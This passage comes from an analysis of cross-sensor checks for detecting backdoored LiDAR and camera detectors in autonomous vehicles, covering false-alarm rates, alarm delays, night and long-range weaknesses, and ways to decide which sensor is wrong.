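That is 7,200 an hour, which no driver would tolerate. The obvious remedy is to require that a conflict last for several frames. Let $r$ be the number of frames per second, $N$ the number of objects, $p$ the share of objects in conflict at any moment, and $q$ the probability that a conflict continues into the next frame. If an alarm requires $k$ frames in a row and each uninterrupted conflict counts once, the rate of false alarms is

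$$A=rNp\,(1-q)\,q^{\,k-1}$$

If errors are independent from frame to frame, $q$ equals $p$. But a half-hidden car usually stays half-hidden for a while, so a realistic $q$ is much higher. The table compares independent errors with conflicts that have an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame.

| Frames in conflict before an alarm | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, persistent errors |
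|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,128 | 1,440 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 922 |
| 10 | practically none | 193 |

Requiring three frames of disagreement almost eliminates false alarms when errors are independent, but still leaves one every four seconds when errors persist across frames. Requiring a full second of disagreement still leaves about three a minute in that case. The 1% disagreement rate is also optimistic. A camera detector that misses 10% of the cars found by the LiDAR would raise every number in the last column about tenfold.

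The vehicle can reduce alarms by checking only objects in its path. With one relevant object instead of 20, the persistent errors cause about 46 false alarms an hour with three frames and about 10 with ten frames. Either rate would still be too high for emergency braking, though perhaps acceptable for a mild response such as leaving more distance. Attacks are presumably far rarer than ordinary conflicts, so nearly every alarm would be false even after these improvements.

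Persistence also delays the response to a real attack. Let $c$ be the probability that the attack produces a conflict in a given frame. If frames are independent, the average number of frames until $k$ conflicts in a row is

$$E=\frac{1-c^k}{(1-c)\,c^k}$$

In the road test with the cargo bag, Zhang and colleagues' backdoor hid the car in 96% of scans. If a separate camera detector finds the car in 90% of frames, $c$ is about 0.86, and three conflicts in a row take four frames on average. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the vehicle travels 6 m in that time. A reliable backdoor is therefore easy to notice under good conditions, because the sensors conflict in almost every frame.

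### When one sensor can't contradict the other

At night, the camera detector might find the same car in only 30% of frames. The probability of a conflict then falls to 0.29, and it takes about 57 frames on average to get three conflicts in a row. The vehicle would travel 86 m before the alarm, probably too far to avoid a collision. The alarm is later than during the day because the camera misses the car more often, not because the backdoor is stronger.

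At long range, the LiDAR has less data on a car than the camera does. The same beam-spacing estimate gives about 260 LiDAR points on the rear of a car at 20 m but only about 29 at 60 m, where the camera's image of the car is still 19 pixels wide and 18 high. If a camera-only trigger hides the distant car, the LiDAR detector may have too few points to detect it. Occlusion can weaken either sensor, depending on which part of the car is visible from that sensor's position on the roof or behind the windscreen.

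Developers can make the check less sensitive in these conditions, for example by ignoring missing camera detections after dark. This prevents many false alarms, but an attacker who knows or guesses the rule can wait for nightfall. A rule that always uses the LiDAR result is worse, because it discards the camera's evidence in daylight too. If a LiDAR-only trigger hides the car from the LiDAR detector in 96% of scans, the system also misses it in 96% of scans, even when the camera detector clearly detects it.

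A rule that trusts the LiDAR whenever the sensors disagree can look sensible during development. The fused detectors in the missing-sensor tests all lost much more accuracy without LiDAR than without cameras. If a developer finds that the LiDAR is right in nine out of ten disagreements on clean data, trusting it minimises ordinary errors. A network trained to settle disagreements would probably learn the same preference. But disagreements on clean data don't show which sensor to trust when a trigger is present.

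The check could also fail if it compares the camera detector with the fused detector instead of a separate LiDAR detector. When the fused detector relies heavily on LiDAR, most of its disagreements with the camera detector on clean data may be camera errors. The developer might then raise the alarm threshold until the camera can hardly ever trigger an alarm, so that the check, like the fused detector it monitors, is dominated by LiDAR.

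### Deciding which sensor is wrong

When the two detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If only the camera detector reports a car, a LiDAR trigger may have hidden a real car, or the camera detector may have mistaken a picture on a billboard for a real one.

A majority vote among a camera detector, a LiDAR detector and a fused detector doesn't solve this. If the LiDAR and fused detectors were trained on the same poisoned point clouds, both miss the triggered car and outvote the camera detector two to one. The three results are separate evidence only if the detectors' errors are independent. Radar could provide a separate measurement, although *Safety in Embodied AI* cites an attack in which a single object misled camera, LiDAR and radar.

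Earlier frames can sometimes help. The same survey describes 3D-TC2, which checks whether a 3D detector's predictions are consistent over time. If the LiDAR detector has tracked a car for two seconds and then loses it while the camera still detects it, the LiDAR detector is probably wrong. But if the trigger is on the car's roof from the start, the backdoor may hide the car from the first frame, leaving no earlier detection to compare.

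The raw point cloud may be more useful. A program can search the space in front of the vehicle for clusters of points above the road surface without classifying them. Because it doesn't learn from annotated scenes, poisoned data can't make it ignore a car with a cargo bag. If the camera detects a car and there is a solid cluster at the same place, the LiDAR detector has probably missed the car. This check would work against disappearance attacks at close range, but at long range a cluster may have only a few points, and the check could not correct a wrong class.

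If the evidence remains unclear, the vehicle has to act without knowing which detector failed. Slowing down for an object that only one sensor detects protects against hitting a car hidden from the other, but it also lets an attacker slow the vehicle with a phantom object in either sensor. A gradual response limits the harm from both errors. The vehicle can first increase its following distance, which causes little disruption if the alarm is false, and brake harder only if the sensors still disagree as it gets closer and both have a better view.
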